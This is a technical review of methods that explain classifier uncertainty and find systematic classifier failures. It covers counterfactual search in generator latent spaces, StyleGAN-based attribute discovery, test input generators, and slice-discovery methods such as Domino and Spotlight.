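A digit that looks like both a 7 and a 9 can be changed into a clear 7 or a clear 9, but one CLUE search finds only one of them. *δ-CLUE* (2021) runs several searches from random starting codes and keeps each one within a distance δ of the original code. Many of the results are near-duplicates, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) introduces ∇-CLUE, which adds a term that rewards differences between them.

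Ley and colleagues' third method, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift in the latent space that turns uncertain members of a class into certain ones. On MNIST, after about 18 seconds of training, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per image, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. GLAM-CLUE requires a known or guessed class for each input. When Ley and colleagues applied it to uncertain 4s, the classifier labelled 98% of the results as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE. The classifier confidently labelled the other 13% of CLUE's results as the wrong digit. Ley and colleagues did not run a new user study.

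*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) applies a similar latent search to larger images. Its confidence score multiplies the MSP by an estimate of the probability that the image is in-distribution, so it can also be low for unfamiliar images with a high MSP. The estimate depends on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the image. Pohland and Tomlin tested the method on images of simulated lunar terrain and German speed limit signs, with six known causes of low confidence: unfamiliar objects or digits, brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation.

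The search produced a high-confidence image in 98% of the lunar cases and 100% of the sign cases, but passing the image through the autoencoder without any search also did so in 89% and 75% of cases. These rates probably make both methods look better than they are, because the score is higher for images that the autoencoder reconstructs well, and the counterfactuals come from the same autoencoder.

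Pohland and Tomlin then asked a language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, to name the cause. On the lunar images, it was right in 19% of cases without a counterfactual and 36% with one from the latent search. Most of the gain came from noise, where accuracy rose from 6% to 73%, while for brightness it rose only from 1% to 10%. After fine-tuning on examples with known causes, the model was almost always right even without a counterfactual. Users who know which causes to expect and have labelled examples of them may therefore not need counterfactuals.

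No direct successor to the MSP-conditioned GAN seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Much of the related work instead uses uncertainty to constrain counterfactuals that change the predicted class. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) keeps counterfactuals out of regions of high uncertainty, and *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires high confidence and low variance across plausible models. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses separate terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty when searching for counterfactuals. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) trains a generator to produce such counterfactuals in one pass and optimises it over many plausible classifiers. These methods should make counterfactuals more reliable, but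 they do not explain why the classifier was uncertain about the original input.

### Inputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong

Booth and colleagues generated a scene of cylinders and cubes for which a classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. Generating images with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) would miss this kind of error. Generating images with a high MSP would find few errors if the classifier is calibrated, because it would correctly classify 99 out of 100 images with an MSP of 0.99. It would also correctly classify 70 out of 100 images with an MSP of 0.7, so many uncertain images are not errors.

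CLUE also does little to explain confident errors. If the classifier gives the wrong digit a probability of 0.99 and another digit the rest, the entropy is about 0.06. With $\lambda_x=0.03$, removing all of this entropy would offset the penalty for a change of less than two pixels, so the search would mostly improve the VAE's copy of the original. Antorán and colleagues only apply CLUE to roughly the most uncertain 20% of inputs. For confident predictions, they recommend existing methods that show which features led to the prediction, but on a confident error, these would explain the wrong answer without indicating that it is wrong. A Bayesian network may be uncertain where a single network is confident, which would let CLUE explain some of these errors, but not if all the plausible networks rely on the same misleading attribute.

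It might help to condition the GAN on the true class probability instead of the MSP, an alternative that Le Coz and colleagues list. This is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The GAN could then be used to generate 8s to which the classifier gives a probability of only 0.01 of being an 8. If the images really showed 8s, the classifier would misclassify all of them. However, the classifier's training error on clean MNIST was only 1.2%, so the GAN would have few misclassified examples to learn from.

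Booth and colleagues find confident errors by leaving a class out of the generator's training data. They trained a GAN on every digit except 1, then searched for images that the classifier was confident were 1s, and found thin 8s. This method requires training a new generator for each class left out. In one of their methods, Wei and colleagues use a diffusion model to search for images that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes. If such an image has a single correct label, at least one of the classifiers is wrong, but the method cannot find errors that both classifiers share.

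Looking only at confident predictions can change which of two classifiers looks safer. Booth and colleagues compared a classifier trained on house numbers with a version adapted to MNIST using unlabelled digits. The adapted classifier was more accurate on MNIST overall (71% against 61%). But when each classifier was tested on generated digits for which it was highly confident, the adapted one was less accurate (72% against 80%). The second comparison used only 100 hand-labelled images per classifier.

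Mislabelled images are a further difficulty. According to the dataset's labels, Booth and colleagues' classifier misclassified 84 MNIST test images with at least 85% confidence. When they relabelled these images by hand, they found that 60 of the original labels were wrong. A generator trained to imitate confident errors would therefore learn largely from images that the classifier had got right.

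## Directions in a generator's latent space that lead to failure

One way to find a classifier's errors is to change an ordinary image until the prediction changes. If the same change in a generator's latent space lowers the classifier's accuracy on many images, it may correspond to an attribute that causes systematic failures.

### Natural adversarial examples

The best-known way to change a prediction is to alter the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss L:

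$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The effects of these tiny changes add up. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if the loss has an average slope of 0.05 per pixel, changing each pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by about 3.9, enough to reduce the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.02. But no pen or scanner would produce the added pattern, so it doesn't help much in finding which ordinary digits the classifier gets wrong.

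Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search a GAN's latent space instead. They train a generator G on digits, and a second network, the inverter I, to estimate the code of a given image. For an image x and a classifier f, they look for the nearest code whose image gets a different prediction:

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{z}\lVert z-I(x)\rVert\ \text{ subject to }\ f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

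The search draws 5,000 random codes near I(x) and widens the range in small steps until a decoded image changes the prediction. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a random forest, which has no gradients. Because a code has only 64 numbers, the search, like CLUE's, has little room to construct pixel noise. In one case, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small convolutional network, predict a 3.

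Zhao and colleagues use the distance between the two codes as a measure of robustness. On 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.7% accuracy. Distance and accuracy were strongly correlated across 80 other classifiers. In a small pilot study, people said the images looked handwritten 88% of the time for the forest and 71% for LeNet.

The search checks only whether the classifier's prediction changes, and the true label may change too. The latent space contains all ten digits, so the search would succeed even against a perfect classifier, by moving until a 5 had really become a 3. Zhao and colleagues assume that small steps preserve the class, and they acknowledge that larger ones sometimes do not. In photographs, their search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening the roof, narrowing the building or turning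 a tree into a tower, and "tower" may well be correct for the altered images.

Even if LeNet is wrong about the altered 5, this one example does not show whether LeNet usually fails on 5s with a faint vertical stroke. The search can also change all 64 numbers at once, so a less visible difference may have changed the prediction.

### Ranking the dimensions of StyleSpace

*Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) looks for changes that harm a classifier across many images. It uses StyleGAN2, which has three latent spaces. A random code z passes through several layers to become an intermediate code w. Linear maps then turn w into a style vector s, and each number in s scales the weights for one feature map in the generator. The space of style vectors is called StyleSpace. In the original model for 1024 × 1024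 pixel images, z and w have 512 numbers each and s has 9,088. Changing one number in s often changes a single visual attribute, with little effect on the rest of the image.

Le Coz and colleagues left half of the MNIST images clean and added blur and then noise to the other half, each at one of three severity levels. The target classifier, a simple convolutional network trained on these data, reached 97% accuracy on the test images. The generator's Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 1.63. FID is the distance between a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings of real images and one fitted to the embeddings of generated images. A value this low means the generator reproduced the overall distribution well, including the corruption. It is weaker evidence of how well the generator reproduced rare digits, where many of the failures may lie.

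To find harmful dimensions, they generate N images of known class and compute how the classifier's output for the true class would respond to a small change in each style number. The score of dimension j is the average slope:

$$g_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, C_{y_n}(G(s_n))}{\partial s_j}$$

Here $C_{y_n}$ is the output for the true class of image n. The size of $g_j$ determines the dimension's rank, and its sign determines whether raising or lowering the dimension does harm. The average can cover all digits or a single class. Next, Le Coz and colleagues take the average style vector of a class and shift one high-ranking dimension until the true class's probability falls to 0.50. They call the resulting image a corner case. (The classifier may still be right at this point, since no other class can have more than the remaining 0.50.)

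Averaging favours dimensions along which moving in the same direction harms the classifier on most images, as a systematic failure requires. But it can hide an attribute such as stroke thickness if thick strokes confuse the classifier on some digits and thin strokes on others. The slope also doesn't account for how much a dimension normally varies. If two dimensions have equal slopes, one that ranges over ten units can do far more harm than one that ranges over a tenth of a unit.

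Another problem arises if the output in the formula is a softmax probability, as in the corner-case search. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a few uncertain digits could determine the ranking. This may partly explain why some high-ranking dimensions had no effect on the classification of the average digits. Le Coz and colleagues skipped these dimensions when they made the corner cases.

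### Noise, deformation, faintness and occlusion

Of the ten highest-ranking dimensions, three mainly added noise, three deformed the digit, one made it fainter, and three hid parts of it. Le Coz and colleagues labeled the dimensions by looking at the images. They had deliberately added only the noise. A standard set of image corruptions would not have tested for deformed digits. Half of the training images were blurred, but none of the labels mentions blur.

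The corner cases for the digit 4 showed noise or distorted strokes, while those for the digit 3 turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5. If a 3 has really become an 8, the classifier is right to give "3" a lower probability, so the image does not show a classifier failure.

Le Coz and colleagues also plotted accuracy against an image's distance in StyleSpace from the centre of the correctly classified images. A classifier trained on clean digits lost accuracy faster than one trained on corrupted digits, and 3s and 9s were harder to classify than 0s and 7s. The curves depend on several choices. Accuracy did not fall steadily when the distance included most or all dimensions, so they recommend using fewer, for example 100. They also removed the most distant images because these were few and of worse quality.

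Each curve has its own centre and set of dimensions, so two classifiers may have been tested on different kinds of change at the same distance. Comparing them on the same generated images would be fairer. The experiments also used only generated digits. Applying the method to real digits would require estimating their style vectors.

### Training the generator with the classifier

An ordinary GAN may not be able to generate the details that a classifier uses. If a generator of retinal photographs leaves out small lesions, no direction in its latent space can reveal that a classifier depends on them. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a real image x into a code, StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x), and the generator produces a reconstruction x′ from both. The loss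 is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and regularisation of StyleGAN2. The third penalises differences between the original image and its reconstruction, and the last penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the two. The reconstruction therefore has to keep details that affect the classifier's output, even if they occupy only a few pixels. The encoder also lets StylEx explain predictions on real images.

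After training, an algorithm called AttFind searches for attributes that push images towards a class y. It takes images that the classifier assigns to other classes, raises and lowers each style number in turn, and measures the change in the logit of y. It selects the change with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that effect was large, and repeats the search on the rest. Later attributes can therefore explain images that the first one does not. Measuring actual changes instead of slopes takes a lot of computation. With 9,088 style numbers, two directions and 100 images, one round would require about 1.8 million generated images.

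To test whether the attributes matter, the StylEx team changed up to ten of them on each of 1,000 images and counted how often the prediction changed. They compared StylEx with a version whose generator was trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
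| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas, where the other generator produced only healthy-looking images.

The tests with human subjects measured whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and chose which of two others showed the same attribute, so guessing would give 50%. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. For attributes that an earlier method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 65% to 91% of the time. Other participants described each attribute in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions had at least one word in common, and everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the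 age classifier.

These results show that people can name the attributes StylEx finds, but the results do not identify failures, because the attributes explain correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Glasses affect the predicted age. Since wearing glasses does not change a person's age, the classifier may fail on young people who wear them. Confirming this would require comparing error rates for young people with and without glasses.

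### StylEx on medical images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye and retina and on chest X-rays. They shifted each style number by a multiple of its standard deviation. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then discussed the attributes that changed the predictions most often.

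Some attributes were well-known signs of disease, such as the spoke-shaped opacities of a cataract. Others suggested that the classifier was relying on quirks of the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability both of low haemoglobin and of the patient being female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a clue. If so, the classifier might miss more cases among women who don't wear makeup.

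An X-ray's exposure also affected whether the classifier labeled it abnormal, although the paper calls the harmful change overexposure in one passage and underexposure in another. The panel suggested that exposure had this effect because portable X-ray machines produce more variable images and hospitals tend to use them for sicker patients.

Lang and colleagues present these interpretations as hypotheses and state that their method cannot establish causes. The specialists could not describe some of the attributes, and large shifts sometimes produced unrealistic images. StyleGAN also requires many images taken in a standard way, so it works less well on images such as skin photographs with varied backgrounds, poses and distances.

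### Imperfect disentanglement and limited access

All the StyleSpace methods trace a change in the prediction to one attribute, which assumes that the dimensions are disentangled, meaning that each dimension controls only one attribute. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for StyleSpace and 0.54 for the space of intermediate codes w. They prefer StyleGAN to diffusion models because it is faster and has a better disentangled latent space, but they acknowledge that no available space is perfect.

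The DETECT system automates the naming of latent directions. It first selects the style dimensions that most affect the classifier's output and shifts each one by a fixed amount. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then classifies the visible change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, removing the glasses is relevant and changing the eyebrows is irrelevant. DETECT labels an irrelevant attribute spurious if changing it shifts the target class's logit by more than a threshold. If a shift changes a relevant attribute and slightly alters something else, DETECT ignores the side effect, even though it could have caused the change in prediction.

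Under DETECT's formal definition, a single pair of images is enough to make an attribute spurious, which is a much weaker requirement than a higher error rate across many images. A shift in one logit also may not change the class probabilities, if the other logits shift by the same amount. DETECT's findings are therefore better treated as hypotheses to test. One is that fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as visual traits that often occur together, while weakly supervised transformers relied more on global cues, such as the surroundings.

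Computing exact gradients requires access to the classifier's weights, which the buyer of a commercial classifier may not have. StylEx also needs this access, because its generator learns from a loss that passes through the classifier. DETECT can instead estimate the gradient by slightly changing one style number at a time and running the classifier again. This needs only the logits, but for 9,088 style numbers it takes 9,088 extra images per starting image, whereas a single backward pass computes the exact gradient.

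### How often the label survives

Software engineers use the term "test input generators" for programs that search for misclassified inputs. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people check images from five such programs by labelling them. An image counted as valid if people could assign it to one of the task's classes. A valid image counted as a genuine misclassification only if it still showed the original class. Two people labelled each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two labels differed.

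SINVAD, which searches the latent space of a VAE, made valid images of house numbers 90% of the time. But only 9% of the valid images still showed the original digit, so about 8% of all the images exposed genuine classifier errors. On MNIST, all its images were valid and 58% kept their label. DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, preserved 99% of the labels on MNIST but only 50% on house numbers. Slight noise rarely turns one digit into another, so some of the house number labels were probably lost because the original images are hard to read. All the starting digits were 5s, so the rates may differ for other digits.

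Automatic checks did not solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that reject images a VAE reconstructs badly, and both accepted every house-number image generated by SINVAD. A VAE can easily reconstruct a clear 3 made from a 5, so reconstruction error can't be used to detect that the label has changed. If the classifier correctly labels that image a 3, counting the answer as an error would inflate its measured failure rate.

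*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion using the same search. Each search started from a correctly classified image and repeatedly mutated and recombined latent codes, keeping those with the smallest gap between the expected class's probability and the highest other probability. A negative gap meant the prediction had changed. With the larger of two mutation sizes, nearly every search found a misclassified image. The table shows how many of these images both human assessors considered valid and still of the expected class.

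| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The GAN produced the most genuine errors on digits, and the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, produced the most on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion produced about seven times as many as the GAN. (Maryam and colleagues write "32×", which does not match their counts.) The comparison does not isolate the effect of model type, because only Stable Diffusion was trained on images outside the classifier's training data.

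The diffusion model is also slow, taking about 1.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN. With 25 images per iteration, generated one at a time, an average search for a misclassified pizza would take about ten minutes with the diffusion model and 25 seconds with the GAN.

To keep images realistic, Maryam and colleagues limit every number in a latent code to the range seen in ordinary codes. They found this limit essential in preliminary experiments, but it is loose. Random codes of 100 standard normal numbers have a length of about 10. If the limit for each number is 4, a code in which every number equals 4 is allowed, although its length is 40 and the generator was never trained on codes like it.

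Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation as another way to control the search. Truncation keeps a GAN's codes close to the average code so that the images look more typical. They compared random truncation with mixing latent codes, with a binary search to find the best mixture. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, mixing found more faults and produced more varied images, more of which were valid.

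LATTE, the method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), pairs each starting image with "anchors" from other classes and generates one new latent code for each pair, without repeated refinement. A path from a 5 towards a 3 eventually crosses the true boundary between the digits as well as the classifier's boundary, so LATTE also measures how close the new image stays to the original in a network's representation. This distance is more relevant to the label than reconstruction error is, but a small distance does not guarantee that a person would still call the image a 5.

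## Groups of similar errors in the embeddings of real data

Images from a test set already have labels, so searching for failures among them avoids most problems with label validity. But their other attributes usually aren't recorded. For example, classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors use to treat it, and they often fail on patients without one. A hospital can only measure this if somebody has noted which X-rays show a drain.

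Slice discovery is the search for such groups without attribute annotations. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the task formally. A method receives a trained classifier and a labelled dataset, and returns functions that assign inputs to groups. It succeeds if, for every coherent slice on which the classifier underperforms, one of the functions picks out that slice with a precision above a chosen threshold. A slice is coherent if its members share something an expert would recognise. Without this condition the task would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified images has an error rate of 100%.

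### Why ordinary clustering can miss the errors

A clustering algorithm such as k-means groups images whose embeddings are close together. It does not use the classifier's predictions, so it may group the images by breed or colour while the errors are spread over all the clusters. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding of each class before clustering, so that the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. A vision-language model then describes each cluster in five words. This makes it easier to find a group with an unusual background, but the clustering still does not use the classifier's errors.

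One could add the classifier's loss on each image to the embedding as an extra coordinate. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other coordinates have a much larger effect on the distances between images. If an embedding has 128 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random images averages 256. An extra coordinate that is 0 for correct predictions and 1 for errors adds at most 1 to the squared distance.

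### A spotlight on high losses

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for a region of the classifier's feature space where the loss is high. They give image i, with features $f_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

$$k_i=\max\bigl(1-\tau\lVert f_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\bigr),\qquad \max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

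A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. Without the minimum size S, the best spotlight would contain only the image with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset. To find a second group, they lower the losses of the images in the first group and search again.

One test of the spotlight method used a classifier that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces. The first three spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, and faces that were shadowed or partly hidden. One of the next two contained Black faces in poor light, and the other contained Asian faces. The images with the highest losses had no common theme, and neither did the clusters from GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters the features within each class.

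On ImageNet, the spotlights found groups such as tools and dogs, which contain many similar classes. Some of the errors in these groups may be due to images that fit several labels, so a better classifier wouldn't necessarily succeed in a region of high loss.

The method also works on text. A spotlight on a sentiment classifier trained on English highlighted reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative. D'Eon and colleagues had trouble seeing patterns by reading the reviews, so they compared word frequencies. They describe their results on chest X-rays and question answering as more ambiguous.

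### Domino's mixture model

A loss does not show which kind of error the classifier made. If it gives the true class a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether it has missed a collapsed lung or reported one that is not there. Domino therefore models the label $y_i$ and the prediction $\hat y_i$ separately, along with the embedding $z_i$. It maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

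Here $S_j$ is group j. Each group has a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, with a diagonal covariance, and two lists of probabilities, one for the true labels and one for the predictions. In a group of missed collapsed lungs, the most probable label would be "collapsed" and the most probable prediction "normal". Domino fits the groups by expectation-maximisation, as Shao and colleagues did for a mixture of features alone.

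The weight γ determines how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier predicts "normal" for 90% of the images in group A and 10% of those in group B. If γ is 1, a prediction of "normal" favours A by a factor of 9, or 2.2 nats. Suppose also that the two Gaussians have a variance of 1 in each of 128 coordinates, and their means differ by 0.5 in each. The embedding of a typical image from B then favours B by 16 nats, which outweighs the prediction. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a prediction of "normal" favours A by 22 nats, so a typical image from B with that prediction goes to A.

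A large γ can therefore group images that have little in common except the type of error. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the groups look incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does well on them. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those whose label and prediction frequencies differ most.

Domino describes the groups in words, so it needs embeddings of text as well as images. For photographs it uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The subtraction removes what all members of the class share, so a group of misclassified cats should not get just the description "cat".

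### A benchmark of planted slices

Since nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They built training sets in which one subclass was rare, an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the label, or one subclass had many wrong labels. They made 1,235 test cases with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the trained classifier did clearly worse on the group of examples where they had planted the failure.

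The usual score is precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most strongly assigned images that belong to the planted slice. Domino accurately identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare and mislabelled subclasses in photographs, its average precision at 10 was 64%, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

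Domino did worse on correlations in photographs than a baseline that only sorts images by true and predicted class. An example suggests why. Say that 80% of images follow the correlation and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, but it gets 60% of the other images wrong. Then 75% of all errors belong to the planted slice, and picking errors at random already gives a precision of 75%. Correlations account for 706 of the 1,235 test cases, so in more than half of the benchmark a very simple method may be competitive. (It still wouldn't tell the user what the errors have in common.)

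CLIP's embeddings did no better on the trained classifiers than those of BiT, a network trained on images without text, but both beat the classifiers' own features by nearly 15 points. That gap was much smaller for correlations, presumably because a classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it.

### A failure direction for each class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction in CLIP's embedding space along which a class becomes harder. For each class, they label every validation image $c_i=1$ if the classifier was right and $c_i=-1$ if it was wrong. They then train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the two groups:

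$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-c_i(w^{\top}z_i+b)\bigr)$$

The boundary is a flat surface whose normal vector, w, points from the errors towards the correct predictions, so the failure direction is −w. The more negative $w^{\top}z+b$ is, the more an image resembles the errors. Moving along w produces an embedding rather than an image, because w is not a direction in the latent space of a generator, as it would be with a GAN.

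A linear boundary can only use a simple pattern, which is easier to interpret than a list of individual errors. Jain and colleagues measure the strength of the pattern by the SVM's balanced accuracy on held-out images, where 50% is chance. The SVM gives only one direction per class, so if a class has two unrelated failures, it may find the more prominent one or a mixture of both, whereas Domino can put them in separate groups.

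To describe the direction, Jain and colleagues embed a general caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and many more specific captions c. They score each one by

$$w^{\top}\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

Subtracting r leaves only what the extra words add. The caption with the most negative score describes the hard images.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on an age classifier trained on faces that included four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Of the images that the SVMs flagged as errors, 89% showed old women or young men, although these groups made up only 33% of the dataset. They also removed 75% of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100. The caption naming that subclass ranked first for 16 of the 20 classes. Each class had five candidate captions, so random choice would have been right for four classes on average.

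The captions still need interpretation. The top caption for errors on old faces was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The gender is correct, but "young" contradicts the class. Domino's descriptions of the same data included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner".

When Jain and colleagues trained the SVM on the classifier's own features, the SVM mostly reproduced the classifier's confidence. They suspect that the classifier had memorised the few images of old women in its training set, so the features of those images differed from the features of old women in the test set. According to *CASPER* (2026), a later method called LADDER uses the classifier's features but first projects them into a vision-language space. For each class, it then computes the difference between the average embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images, and retrieves sentences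 that match that difference.

Jain and colleagues also looked at X-rays labelled as having no fluid around the lungs. Many of the images flagged by the SVM had been taken from front to back, a position used for patients who are too ill to stand. The published percentages imply that the classifier was wrong on about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of the rest. The position may not be the reason, because sicker patients may also be harder to classify. The SVM flagged 28% of the images, but only 13% were errors, so the classifier was right about more than half of the flagged images.

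### Retraining on the hard images

Jain and colleagues used the captions, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", as Stable Diffusion prompts to generate 100 images per class. They added these images to the training data and retrained the last layer of their target classifier, which had been trained on only a fifth of CIFAR-10 because the full dataset left too few errors to study. The new images improved accuracy on the hard images more than images generated from general captions did.

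They show this gain only in a graph. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.8%, compared with 78.4% for general captions. The hard images were the test images closest to the caption in CLIP's embedding space, so the experiment does not show directly that the classifier improved on white cats on grass.

The results without generated images are easier to assess. On the age dataset, Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the training images that their SVM flagged. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men and from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Using the true annotations to double the weight of all images from these two groups gave 60.0% and 56.9%, so the SVM did nearly as well as the annotations. But accuracy on both groups remained far below the roughly 90% the classifier reached on old men and young women, so the errors were apparently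 easier to find than to fix.

Real images can help more if a large unlabelled or unused pool is available. On CIFAR-100, adding 100 images per broad class raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 71.2% when Jain and colleagues chose the images at random, and to 72.0% when they chose those with the most negative SVM scores.

### From a group of images to a correct hypothesis

A high error rate in a discovered group is weak evidence if the method used the same errors to find the group. Suppose a classifier makes random errors at a rate of 10%, and we divide 10,000 images into 500 groups of 20. The worst group will probably contain at least seven errors, an apparent error rate of 35% or more. A user should measure the error rate again on images the method has not used.

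Planted slices avoid this problem, but the scoring is lenient. Benchmarks usually match each planted slice with the discovered group that fits it best, and a user who doesn't already know the true slices can't do this.

Precision at 10 also doesn't measure whether people can work out what the images have in common. Someone shown ten photographs of white cats on grass might think the problem is the grass, the colour of the cats or the sunlight. Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled user studies to future work, so their benchmark supports only the claim that Domino finds planted groups.

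In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give the annotator the easier task of confirming whether an error belongs to a given slice. The algorithm chooses the examples it is least certain about. In an experiment on toxic comments, it learned to recognise one slice with 85.8% accuracy from 250 of the 12,504 available labels. The slices came from the dataset's annotations, so this experiment does not test whether people can form a hypothesis either. If most comments lie outside the slice, the accuracy would also be less impressive, because always answering "no" would do well.

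### Slices defined by concepts

A description chosen by CLIP may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from these concepts alone.

CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified images. It selects the concepts whose values most affect the model's predictions and fits a Gaussian mixture to those concepts' logits. Extra loss terms favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the model's mistakes about them. It describes each group by the concepts that most affect membership in it.

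Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known slices. In Waterbirds, land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. In their version of CelebA, the difficult groups are blond men and women with heavy makeup. MetaShift mostly shows cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the task in MNIST-Sum is to add two digits. HiBug2, one of the competing methods, searches combinations of descriptive tags. The table gives the average precision at 10 over five runs, with the two parts of the bottleneck model trained one after the other.

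| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% | 17% |
| MetaShift | 82% | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| MNIST-Sum | 95% | 44% | 17% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

K-means ignores errors, so its low scores are to be expected. Konforti and colleagues suggest that Spotlight does badly because a high loss does not distinguish between types of failure.

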